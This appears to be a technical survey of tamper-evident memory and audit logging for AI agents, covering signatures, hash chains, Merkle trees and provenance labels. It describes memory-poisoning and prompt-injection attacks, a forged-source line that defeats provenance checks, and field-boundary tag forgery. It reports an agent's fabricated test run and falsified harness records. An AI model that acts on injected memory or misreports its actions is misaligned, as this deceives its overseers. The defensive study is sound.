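If five services read a shared memory and check its HMACs themselves, all five can forge entries, because the key that checks an HMAC can also create one. HMAC may still be acceptable when one company runs everything behind a single signing service. It works less well between two organisations, because neither can prove to an outsider that the other wrote an entry. Speed is a weak reason to choose HMAC. Checking an HMAC takes under a microsecond in SMSR and MemLineage's operations take under a millisecond, and both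 times are negligible next to a call to the model.

Separate keys for the user, the agent and each tool only help if the system stores them separately. MemLineage allows the host program to hold the agent's private key. If that program also holds the other keys, an attacker who takes it over can sign as the user, the agent or any tool. An agent that runs commands must also have no access to the key file.

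Sharma recommends keeping the key in a secrets manager or a hardware security module, a device that computes tags without releasing the key. The device prevents attackers from copying the key, but an attacker who controls the harness could still use the device to sign false entries.

The list that links public keys to principals needs protection, even though the keys themselves aren't secret. Anyone who can replace a principal's public key with their own can sign as that principal without stealing the private key. An early version of MemLineage silently overwrote the existing key when someone registered the same principal again. MemLineage now rejects the second registration and makes key replacement a separate operation.

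### What happens to old entries when the key changes

Operators replace keys regularly so that a stolen key works for only a limited time. Sharma recommends replacing them every 30 to 90 days, or at least every seven days to limit the damage from a compromised signing service. But in SMSR, each replacement invalidates every earlier memory. With a seven-day cycle, the support agent would have lost Monday's summary by the time the customer came back a week later.

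One alternative is to store a key identifier with each record. An open-source agent-memory library on docs.rs does this for its records of what an agent has read, so that a checker can look up the old key after the key changes. Because these records use HMACs, the old key must remain available to check old records, and anyone who obtains it can forge an entry dated before the change. With Ed25519, the operator can destroy the old private key and keep only the public key for checking.

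Neither scheme helps if the thief copied the signing key before the operator replaced it. The thief can still backdate entries by choosing an earlier date before computing the tag. To tell these from genuine old entries, the operator needs independent evidence of which entries existed before the theft, such as a tamper-evident log held elsewhere.

The operator could also check every old entry and sign it again with the new key. This preserves the agent's memory after a routine key change, but after a key theft it would give the thief's entries valid new signatures.

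### Which fields a signature must cover

A tag protects only the bytes used to compute it. If the store keeps the writer's name in an unsigned column, someone with access can change "customer" to "manager" and the tag will still match.

| Field | What an attacker could do if the tag didn't cover it |
|---|---|
| Content | Change the approved refund from $10 to $1,000 |
| Writer | Present a customer's claim as a manager's |
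| Source | Present text from a web page as a result from the order database |
| Session or user | Copy one customer's entry into another customer's memory |
| Time | Present an expired approval as a current one |
| Nonce, a value used only once | Insert the same entry many times |

MemLineage signs each entry's content, writer, time, nonce and trust level, along with hashes of the original source and of the prompt at the time of writing. It also signs the list of earlier entries that contributed to the new one, but it has no separate field for the session. SMSR's tag covers only the content, session and time.

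Inserting a copy of a genuine record is called a replay. Suppose the shop's agent has one signed lesson saying that repeat customers' orders don't need an address check. An attacker who can write to the database inserts nine copies, each with the original tag, and the lesson now seems to have ten sources. All ten tags are valid in SMSR. Sharma suggests detecting near-duplicates when the agent writes an entry, but this wouldn't catch copies that an attacker inserts directly into the database.

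A nonce prevents replay only if the checker stores the nonces it has already received. The limit on reuse must also depend on the type of record. A permission to issue one refund should work once, but the agent needs to read a memory many times. The system should therefore reject a second insertion of the same memory but allow repeated reads.

Leong's prototype rejected any record that was more than 300 seconds old or reused a nonce. That time limit is reasonable for an approval, but Monday's summary would expire long before the customer returned. In the test, the prototype rejected all 750 bad records, including records with forged tags, altered content or reused nonces, stale records, and unsigned text. Leong describes this as a test that the code works correctly, because a correct check always rejects such records.

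A separate set of tests found one mistake. The program calculated a record's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time, so a record dated ten minutes in the future had a negative age and passed as fresh. Only someone with access to the signing key could have exploited this. Leong fixed it by making the program reject records dated more than five seconds in the future.

Single-use tokens can also fail to prevent repeated actions. Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that when an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, it may receive a new token for an approval it has already used. Each token is valid and unused, so a customer could get two refunds from one approval. The token issuer can prevent this by keeping a permanent count of how often each approval has led to an action.

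Some attacks succeed even when the tag covers every field. An attacker could delete a signed entry, or put back an older signed version of a policy after the company has changed it. Every remaining tag would still be valid, because each one covers a single record, not the whole store.

### When two records produce the same bytes

To sign several fields, a program has to combine them into one sequence of bytes. The simplest method is to join them end to end, but then different records can produce the same result:

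| Content | Session | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| pay 10 | 5abc | pay 105abc |
| pay 105 | abc | pay 105abc |

A tag for the $10 payment is therefore also valid for the $105 payment. The attacker can make this change without the key by copying the tag and moving the boundary between the fields.

The same trick can cut off the end of a sentence. Suppose a genuine entry reads "Refunds are allowed only with a manager's approval" and its session field is "5abc". An attacker could insert a record with the content "Refunds are allowed" and move the remaining words to the start of the session field. The joined bytes are unchanged, so the tag is still valid.

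A separator such as a vertical bar doesn't solve the problem if the content can contain that character too. One reliable fix is to write the length of each field before it:

| Content | Session | With length prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| pay 10 | 5abc | `6:pay 104:5abc` |
| pay 105 | abc | `7:pay 1053:abc` |

A program decodes the upper string by reading the number 6, taking exactly six characters, and then reading the next length. Only one pair of fields can produce each string, so the encoding E is injective, meaning that if E(r) = E(s), then r and s are the same record.

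The same record must also produce the same bytes every time, or genuine entries will fail the check. Ordinary JSON, a common text format for data, doesn't guarantee this, because two programs may list the same fields in different orders. A canonical encoding allows only one way to write each record. MemLineage uses canonical CBOR, a compact binary format that fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers and requires every item's length to be included. MemLineage also rejects malformed records before checking the signature.

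In SMSR's formula, the tag covers content ‖ session ‖ timestamp, where ‖ means joining strings. The paper doesn't specify separators or lengths. A program that followed the formula literally would be open to the attack above, unless it enforced a fixed format for sessions and timestamps. The paper doesn't describe how its published code encodes the fields, so anyone reusing the code would need to check this first.

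Sharma proves that an attacker without the key has at most a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of making a new valid tag. This bound doesn't cover copying an existing tag, and the attacker in SMSR's threat model may have a stolen backup, which would contain many valid tags.

### What SMSR's first component achieved

Sharma tested SMSR on a simulated agent that answered employees' questions about company policy. Its memory held ten signed policies, and the attacker inserted one or three false ones written to look like ordinary updates. The 15 scenarios covered topics such as the spending limit, the deadline for reporting data breaches and the requirements for multi-factor login. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the agent and the judge of its answers.

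Without a defence, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the variant of the attack. A filter that looked for suspicious keywords and unusual text reduced the rate only to 87% to 100%. With HMAC tags, the rate was 0% for every variant. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the tags.

The harness removed unsigned entries before the model saw them, so the 0% result is mainly evidence that the removal worked. The experiment doesn't test copied tags or shifted field boundaries.

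In these tests, the attacker wrote unsigned records directly to the database. Sharma calls these attacks "MINJA-style", but in MINJA the agent saves the false records, so a system like SMSR would sign them and the 0% result doesn't apply to MINJA.

### Can a filter that reads only the text be enough?

Sharma also presents an impossibility theorem to argue that memory needs signatures or some other proof of origin. The theorem covers any deterministic filter f that takes a memory m and a query q and returns 1 to admit the memory or 0 to reject it. It states that every such filter admits some harmful memory m*, meaning f(m*, q) = 1.

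The proof starts with a fluent text on the same subject as the query and adds a false claim. If the text is long enough, adding the claim hardly changes the embedding, so the entry still looks relevant. Sharma concludes that it passes the filter.

As stated, the theorem is false. A filter that always returns 0 is a counterexample, because it is deterministic and never admits a harmful memory. That filter is useless, but a useful one can also be a counterexample, such as a filter that admits only memories whose exact text is on a list that a reviewer has approved. The proof shows only that a false entry can pass a test of relevance.

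A weaker version of the claim does hold, because a filter that sees only an entry's text can't always separate true entries from false ones. Suppose one shop requires approval for refunds above $500 and another for refunds above $5,000. The filter must treat an entry stating either threshold the same way in both shops. If it admits the correct threshold in each shop, it must also admit the other shop's threshold, which is wrong there. To do better, it needs information beyond the text, such as an approved list, the shop's own records or proof of who wrote the entry.

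The theorem also doesn't cover filters that use randomness or compare several memories with one another. Even a correct version would show that reading the text isn't enough, without showing that signing is.

### A valid signature on a false entry

A signature doesn't make an entry true. If a customer convinces the agent that a manager approved a refund, the harness signs the claim, and the result is a false entry with a valid signature.

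In Sharma's tests, signing did little to stop an attacker who was a legitimate user and whose entries received valid tags. With SMSR's signing component in place, the attack still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. In a more realistic test, the attacker only sent messages through the agent's normal interface, and the agent itself saved and signed the false policy. The agent retrieved the false entry as a candidate in all 150 trials and, with no defence, gave the attacker's answer in 65.3% of them. Signing alone would have let all of those entries through, so SMSR adds a voting step for such cases.

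In Leong's sandbox, some validly signed records contained an attacker's request to delete files in a folder where the agent had delete permission. The agent deleted the files in 31 of 42 trials. *MemLineage* also reports that signatures alone failed once the agent rewrote an attacker's text as its own entry.

The label the model sees on a record therefore needs careful wording. Leong's prototype introduced each accepted record as a "verified memory record". The harness had verified only the tag, but a model could easily take the phrase to mean someone had checked the facts. A description such as "saved by the support agent after a customer conversation" would be more accurate.

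Signatures are still useful after an operator discovers a false entry. If the signed fields identify the session in which the agent saved the entry, the operator can find everything else the agent saved in that session. Without signatures, an intruder with database access could have changed those fields to hide related entries or to blame another customer.

### Text that reaches the model by other routes

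The check on memory runs only when the harness loads a memory. If the forged notice about deleting files arrives in a tool result, nothing checks its tag. Leong concludes that signing only memory leaves part of the attack surface uncovered, and that every channel that carries untrusted content needs the same kind of check. The paper appeared in August 2026, and its October revision withdrew several headline figures, but this conclusion doesn't depend on them because it follows from where the check runs.

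To estimate the benefit of wider coverage, Leong gave 37 models prepared conversations in which an attacker's text appeared in memories, tool results or task lists. Replacing unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed cut the average attack success rate from 45.2% to 2.5%. With the notice in place, no attack through a memory record or a tool result succeeded in 10,245 responses. Some models still took the harmful action in the other scenarios because the rest of the conversation suggested it. The experiment simulated signature checks by editing the text and didn't verify any signatures.

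Covering every channel can also block legitimate work. In another of Leong's tests, full enforcement reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero but blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool. That version based its decisions on labels naming each source, so the result is better evidence about overly broad rules than about signatures.

Most websites don't sign their pages in a form that an agent's harness can check, and the owner of a malicious page could sign it too. The harness can instead sign a statement that a particular tool returned the text at a particular time. That statement is only evidence if the harness has its own record of which tool produced the text.

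### Forged statements of origin

In the study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a source check because the system took this information from the text itself. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks sequences of events against formal rules. Many of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks. No agent ran during the study, so the results show what the rules would have flagged.

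The first five rules tested were general ones, such as requiring approval before a payment. On the AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged payments whether or not anyone had authorised them.

Rules that considered where information came from were better at separating attacks from ordinary activity. Such a rule might allow a payment only if the recipient's account number came from the company's address book. But a single planted line made a simple rule of this kind miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

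Suppose an attacker sends an email containing a bank account number and the line "Source: company address book". The agent reads the email, so the line becomes part of the trace. A simple check searches the trace for evidence that the number came from the address book, finds the attacker's line and allows the payment. Signing the trace wouldn't help, because the trace accurately records what the email said.

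The solution is to bind each tool result to the call that produced it:

1. When the model requests a tool, the harness creates a unique identifier and records the tool's name and arguments with it.
2. When the tool finishes, the harness attaches the identifier to the result in a separate field that the text can't change.
3. The harness saves the identifier and a hash of the result where the agent can't edit them.
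4. Before a payment, the checker looks for the account number in the result of an address book call that the harness actually issued.

The attacker's line is now just part of an email. The attacker can name any source in it, but the harness has a record of an email call and no record of an address book call that returned that number. Kekatos and colleagues found that binding the source information to the lookup that produced it stopped the planted-line attack, without missing more attacks or flagging more harmless runs. They tested this on recordings, so attackers could not adapt to the new check.

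The same records would expose the Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test run, because the harness never issued that call and so would have no identifier for it. A fake record in the model's text would also fail the check, because the checker reads identifiers from the harness's own records.

A bound result can still be false. If the attacker has already added an account to the address book, a genuine lookup will return that account. A genuine fetch of the carrier's tracking page returns whatever the page's author wrote, so the harness also needs to record how much trust to give the source behind each tool.

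## How can a log reveal that it was changed later?

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $1,000 by mistake, and someone with access to the log deletes the entry that recorded it. The signatures on the remaining entries are still valid, so the deletion will show only if the entries are linked to one another.

### Hash chains

The simplest connection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

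| Entry | Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports a damaged camera | none |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order | hash of entry 1 |
| 3 | The agent refunds $1,000 | hash of entry 2 |
| 4 | The agent emails the customer | hash of entry 3 |
| 5 | The session ends | hash of entry 4 |

Each hash covers the whole previous entry, including the hash stored in it. If someone changes the refund in entry 3 to $10, that entry no longer matches the hash in entry 4. They can replace the hash in entry 4, but then entry 4 no longer matches the hash in entry 5. They would have to replace the hash in every later entry, and the hash of the last entry would change too.

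*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an agent log format that works this way. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on an authorisation system for agents, describes a chain whose entries are also numbered. Its checker recomputes the chain from the start and reports whether the first break is a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash or an altered entry.

But anyone can compute these hashes. An intruder who controls the whole file can change entry 3, recompute the later links and leave a chain that passes every check. They can also delete entries 4 and 5, because the first three still form a valid chain. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, so a chain that stops early looks suspicious, but the intruder can write a new closing record too.

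If the harness signs each entry together with its stored hash, an intruder without the key can't rewrite the chain, but they can still delete its most recent entries. An intruder who takes over the harness may also get the key.

### Forward-secure keys

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey found a way to protect old entries even if an intruder later steals the key. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a system for sealing records of agent runs, lists their work among its foundations. The logging program uses a new key for every entry and erases the old one. A simplified version works like this:

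1. A trusted machine creates the first key, K₁, gives it to the harness and keeps a copy.
2. The harness uses K₁ to compute an HMAC tag for entry 1.
3. The harness computes the next key, K₂ = H(K₁), where H is a hash function, and erases K₁.
4. It repeats these steps for every entry.
5. An auditor with the copy of K₁ derives all the later keys and checks every tag.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 299 finds K₃₀₀ and can compute every later key from it, so they can forge new entries. But nobody knows a practical way to run the hash function backwards to get K₂₉₉, so the intruder can't change any of the first 299 entries undetected.

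The intruder can still delete entries. If the intruder removes entries 290 to 299 and the log continues at entry 300, the auditor can see the gap. If the log stops at entry 289, every remaining tag is valid, so the auditor needs another source to know that there were more entries. The method also fails if a backup of the harness's memory still contains an old key, and anyone who holds K₁ can forge the whole log.

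### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, a customer who wants proof that the latest hash covers their refund needs data from every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of results, until only one hash is left. This last hash is the root. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                  root
             /            \
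         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4  h5   h6 h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on. To prove that the tree contains entry 3, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. This is called an inclusion proof. A customer who has entry 3 and the root checks it as follows:

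1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root.

If the operator had changed the refund in the tree, the result wouldn't match. The customer sees hashes but no other entries. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for agents' actions, cites a 2009 result by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3 KB proof.

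A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and the operator supplies h5678. The auditor hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the new root. If the operator has changed any of the first four entries, it cannot practically find a value for h5678 that makes the two match.

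If the old log had six entries, the proof consists of the three hashes h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines the first two to rebuild the old root, then uses all three to build the new one.

Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. Its specification, RFC 6962, and the successor, RFC 9162, require one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each internal node before hashing. Otherwise, someone could present an internal node such as h12 as the hash of an entry.

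### Who keeps the latest root

A Merkle tree is no harder to rewrite than a hash chain. An operator who controls the whole log can change an entry, rebuild the tree and announce the new root. Only someone who has kept an old root can detect the change, so the operator has to give roots to a party it doesn't control, a practice called anchoring. An operator can anchor a hash chain in the same way by handing over the hash of its last entry.

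Agent systems use several kinds of anchor. *aiAuthZ* suggests a storage service that blocks changes to saved files, or a public transparency log. *NovaFabric* adds a timestamp from a trusted authority. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that collects events into Merkle trees and can publish the roots on a blockchain. Shah and Kathrotia report that it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries in tests on synthetic workloads. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a log runs within the operator's own trust domain, everyone must still trust the operator. A second database under the same administrator would therefore add little protection.

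Anchoring protects only the entries that an anchored root covers. If the shop anchors a root every hour on the hour, an intruder who gets in at 2:50 can rewrite everything since 2:00. More frequent anchors shorten this window but cost more.

An operator can also keep two logs. It could show the auditor a log with a $10 refund and the customer a log with a $1,000 refund, and give each valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither could detect the deception alone. But if they compared roots for the same number of entries, the roots would differ. If the operator had signed both roots, the signatures would prove that it had issued two versions.

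Readers therefore need a way to compare roots. They can exchange them directly or rely on independent witnesses who sign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. A timestamp alone isn't enough, because the timestamp authority would stamp two conflicting roots. Publishing the roots on a blockchain makes both visible, but only to readers who look for conflicting entries.

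### Erasing personal data

A log that reveals every deletion creates a problem when the operator must delete something. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. If the shop deletes a customer's entry outright, the log looks as if someone has tampered with it.

The usual solution is a tombstone, a record that replaces the deleted one and keeps its hash. In the eight-entry tree, the operator deletes the text of entry 3 but keeps h3. The root stays the same, and proofs for the other entries still work. In a hash chain, the tombstone must keep the original entry's hash because the next entry contains it.

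An intruder could also misuse tombstones by replacing an embarrassing entry with one and claiming a customer had asked for deletion. The log should therefore record who authorised each deletion. The system in *aiAuthZ* adds every redaction to the chain as a new entry. It keeps the agent's decisions in the chain but encrypts the sensitive content and stores it separately, so it can erase the content without breaking any links.

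The remaining hash can reveal personal data if someone can guess the deleted text. If only a ten-digit phone number were unknown, a computer could quickly try every possibility. The shop can prevent this by including a long random value in each entry before hashing it, and erasing that value along with the text. Even then, the tombstone may show that a particular customer contacted the shop at a particular time, and the law may require the shop to erase that too. Because nobody can remove anything from a blockchain later, the shop should publish only roots there.

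### What a harness should record

Tamper evidence is useful only if the log contains what an investigator needs. Shah and Kathrotia propose a single type of record, linked by a hash chain, that the harness writes whenever text moves between the agent's stores. Each record contains:

- the type of transfer, the session and step, the time, and the hash of the previous record
- the component that acted, the responsible principal, and how often the agent has already used the approval
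- identifiers, hashes and trust labels for the text that went in
- the same details for the text that came out, with pointers to full copies kept elsewhere
- the checks that the harness ran, and any constraints from the user that were in force
- for actions and rollbacks, which saved states of the environment, transcript and memory belong with which server cache.

The design assumes that the operator is honest and that nobody has compromised the harness or the model server. An attacker can control anything the agent reads, and so influence what it saves to memory, but can't modify the log.

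Shah and Kathrotia tested fault tracing on 120 faulty runs from a set of 240; the other 120 were harmless. The faulty runs covered six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each: an injected instruction with a forged source, a constraint lost in compaction, a memory that had lost its source's limits on use, an approval reused after a rollback, an incomplete rollback, and a sub-agent that broke its restrictions.

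| What the system recorded | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of model and tool activity | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| All transfers, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% |
| All transfers, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% |

Standard tracing kept no lasting record of approvals, so authorised actions looked unauthorised and many harmless runs were flagged. The version without model-based checks missed only cases where a summary dropped a constraint by paraphrasing it, because comparing strings can't detect a change of meaning.

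The links between pieces of text mattered most for tracing a fault to its cause, but other fields also helped. Without the approval and cache details, the share of faults traced to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 65.0%. Without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text, it fell to 83.3%.

Most types of transfer took about as little time to record as a memory write. Compaction took the longest, with a median of 81.6 microseconds, because the harness compares identifiers before and after. At about 500 bytes per record, a run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte. A company with a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte of records daily, plus any full text and screenshots it kept. Model-based checks also require an extra model call.

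The results are evidence that these fields help find faults. But none of the six faults involved changing the log, so the results don't show whether the hash chain would expose an intruder.

### Identifying a memory store without its log

An investigator may have a copy of an agent's memory but no trustworthy log, for example after someone leaks the memory or moves it to another system. Labels inside the memory that name its owner are weak evidence, because whoever has the copy could have rewritten them. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a watermark in the choices the memory system makes as it saves entries.

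When a memory system saves a fact, it often has several equally good options. For example, it can update one of two related notes, link the new fact to one of several old ones, or choose between two wordings. MEMMARK has the model list a few options and give each a preference score. A secret key then determines the choice, so that on average the choices follow those scores. Someone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the choices in the memory match.

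The system also adds each choice to a Merkle tree with a signed root. It saves the evidence needed to check a choice beside the memory, so the investigator doesn't need the original log.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues tested this on two memory systems with three models each. They recovered the full 40-bit watermark from the final memory alone, but only 15% of it with the wrong key. A choice could carry 1.1 to 1.3 bits on average, depending on its type, so a full watermark needs at least about 30 choices. Answers based on the watermarked memory were about as accurate as before on average, though the score fell by 5.5% on one memory system and rose on the other.

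Like a signature, the watermark identifies who wrote an entry but doesn't show that the entry is true. The method also depends on the evidence stored beside each memory. The researchers report that the check can tell deleted evidence from altered evidence, but an intruder who deletes enough evidence could presumably keep the check from identifying the writer.

### What laws and draft standards require

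The EU AI Act requires record-keeping but doesn't require any specific form of tamper evidence, such as hash chains or signatures. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Articles 19 and 26 generally require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The shop's support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

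The EU has postponed the logging rules since Sharif's March 2026 draft, which gives their start date as August 2026. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

Draft technical standards go further. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. The July version requires tamper-evident audit records that include the agent's identity, the action it requested and the decision on that request. Zhao points out that the minimum fields omit the action's arguments, so a record could show that the agent sent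 an email without showing to whom.

These drafts have no legal force, and they differ on how much independence they require. Sharif's format, an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted, requires a hash chain but makes signatures optional. Another IETF draft, on auditing architecture, makes independent third-party logging optional. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, written for its agent governance toolkit, requires hash-linked logs.

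Two formal standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to completion in September 2026. Zhao couldn't obtain the text of either, so it is unclear whether they will require tamper evidence.

### Events missing from an intact log

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the harness wrote down everything that happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

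Zhao argues that signing a log can't reveal whether the agent left something out. Suppose the log shows two emails, both of which a manager approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log would be identical in both cases, with the same signatures and the same chain, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell which happened.

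Comparing an agent's log with a second record could reveal a discrepancy that the log alone would not. In Zhao's example, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log passes verification but contains only three. The auditor then knows to investigate the fourth email, but the mismatch doesn't prove that the agent sent it, because a person might have used the same account.

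In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a real coding harness, and then made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out one of the model's replies, and in the other half, it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A program outside the harness had recorded the traffic with the model and the processes that started, and comparing its ledger with aider's record exposed all 28 falsehoods.

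In a later test with other models and harnesses, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found omissions that no attacker had caused, in records that looked complete. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Rejected replies of this or one other kind were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs.

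The comparison can miss false text. A model that knew the rules succeeded in adding false text in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. Dai and colleagues then changed the comparison so that each recorded sentence could account for only one entry, and the next 50 attempts failed.

The outside ledger can also accurately record false information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the ledger's copy of the conversation contained the false result. The ledger revealed the change only because it had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which indicated failure. This kind of check can't detect a false statement on a web page, because every accurate record would show that the page contained it.

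The second record also has to be trustworthy. In Dai and colleagues' setup, the agent's operator also ran the ledger. But the model's provider kept its own copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and these matched the ledger exactly. An auditor who can get such copies doesn't have to rely on the operator, at least for what passed between the harness and the model.

Few systems have a second record. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

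### Flooding the log

An attacker who can't alter the log may be able to overwhelm it by triggering a huge number of events. These can fill the buffer where records wait for storage, so that the log never receives the important ones. The attacker can also hide a few suspicious entries among millions of routine ones.

The operator then has to choose whether the agent stops or continues when the log can't keep up. Stopping it until logging recovers gives the attacker a way to shut it down, but letting it continue leaves some of its actions unrecorded. Microsoft's specification requires that recording not block critical operations, which favours letting the agent continue.

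Limiting the number of events each outside user can trigger would reduce the problem. The harness could also number each event before putting it in the buffer. If the buffer then dropped events 5,001 to 5,040, the log would jump from 5,000 to 5,041, and an auditor would know that 40 events were missing, though not what they were.

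## How can a record's untrusted origin survive summarising?

A harness that links each tool result to the call that produced it can trace the text to its source, but only while the text is unchanged. Agents often save a summary instead of the original, and the link doesn't cover the summary because it is new text written by the agent.

### A web page becomes the agent's own note

At the shop, the origin of a text could disappear like this:

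1. A customer asks about a damaged parcel, and the agent fetches the carrier's help page. An attacker has added a line giving a false email address for damage claims. The harness records the page as external text.
2. When the session ends, the agent writes a note for its memory: "Send damage claims to this address, with the customer's contact details."
3. The harness signs the note with the agent's key, because the agent wrote it.
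4. Three weeks later, another customer reports a broken lamp. The harness retrieves the note and checks the signature, and the agent emails the customer's details to the attacker.

The agent had permission to write the note, the signature was valid and nobody had changed the log. The claim's untrusted origin was lost in step 2, when the agent restated a stranger's claim as its own, which security researchers call laundering.

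### How often summaries lose their source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority collapse" for a failure in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits that the claim's source placed on its use. The claim doesn't have to be false or contain an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia report the paper's finding that this failure occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

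The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations from 50 customer service histories. The two conversations in a pair differ only in who makes a particular claim. In one pair, the user says in the first conversation that their home city is Asterhaven, while in the second that claim comes from a third-party report in a tool result. The memory "The user's home city is Asterhaven" is accurate after the first conversation. After the second, it presents the third party's claim as a fact about the user, and the agent might later change the user's profile because of it.

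Seven models each wrote memories from these conversations under seven prompts, making 49 combinations. Five of the prompts adapt the instructions of existing memory software, such as Mem0 and Letta, and the researchers wrote the other two. The "memory systems" in these combinations are therefore prompts, not running products.

The 48 also counts every combination that failed at least once in 350 cases. On average, the models gave the claim too much authority in 17.8% of cases, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 0% to 44.3%. The average was low because the models left the claim out of memory in 74% of cases. When they saved it, they lost its source about two-thirds of the time. The one combination without a failure had saved none of the 350 claims.

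When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and told the models to save it, the failure rate rose to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to record who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents a ready-made memory and a task that depended on it. The agents were supposed to act only if the claim in the memory came from the user.

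| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The bare claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

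With only the bare claim, the agents acted about equally often in both cases, because nothing in the memory distinguished the two. The general warning made them act less often in both. Only the label, a separate field stating what the claim may authorise, made a large difference between the cases. Still, GPT-5.4 mini acted without authority 33.1% of the time when given the bare claim and the label, so enforcing the label in the harness is safer than relying on the model to respect it.

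Correct labels aren't available in practice, so Zhan and colleagues also tested predicted labels. For each new memory, a model picked the message that best supported it, and a fixed rule labelled the memory by that message's role, with user messages able to authorise actions but not tool results. When the whole process was run from conversation to action, the labels cut unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, while successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140.

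The 350 cases come from only 50 histories, and zero failures in 50 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The tests also didn't include text written to mislead the labelling model, though Shah and Kathrotia warn that such models are targets because they read untrusted content. A rule based on message roles would give full authority to the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, because those prompts arrive as user messages.

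### Labels that follow the links between entries

*MemLineage* addresses the same problem by recording which earlier texts each entry came from. Every entry has one of four integrity labels, numbered so that a higher number means less trust:

- 0, trusted: for example, text the user typed
- 1, derived-trusted: written by the model from trusted material
- 2, derived-untrusted: written by the model from untrusted material
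- 3, external: for example, text from a web page.

When the agent saves an entry, the harness links it to its possible parents, which are the texts in the context at the time. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The paper describes three ways to set it:

- The coarse method gives every retrieved parent a weight of 1. It needs no judgment, but it counts texts that had no influence.
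- A second language model reads the parents and the new entry, and scores each parent's influence.
- The attention method adds up how strongly the model attended to each parent while writing. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't provide, and the paper leaves its evaluation to later work.

A link is strong if its weight is above a threshold τ. The new entry c inherits the worst label among its strong parents:

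trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

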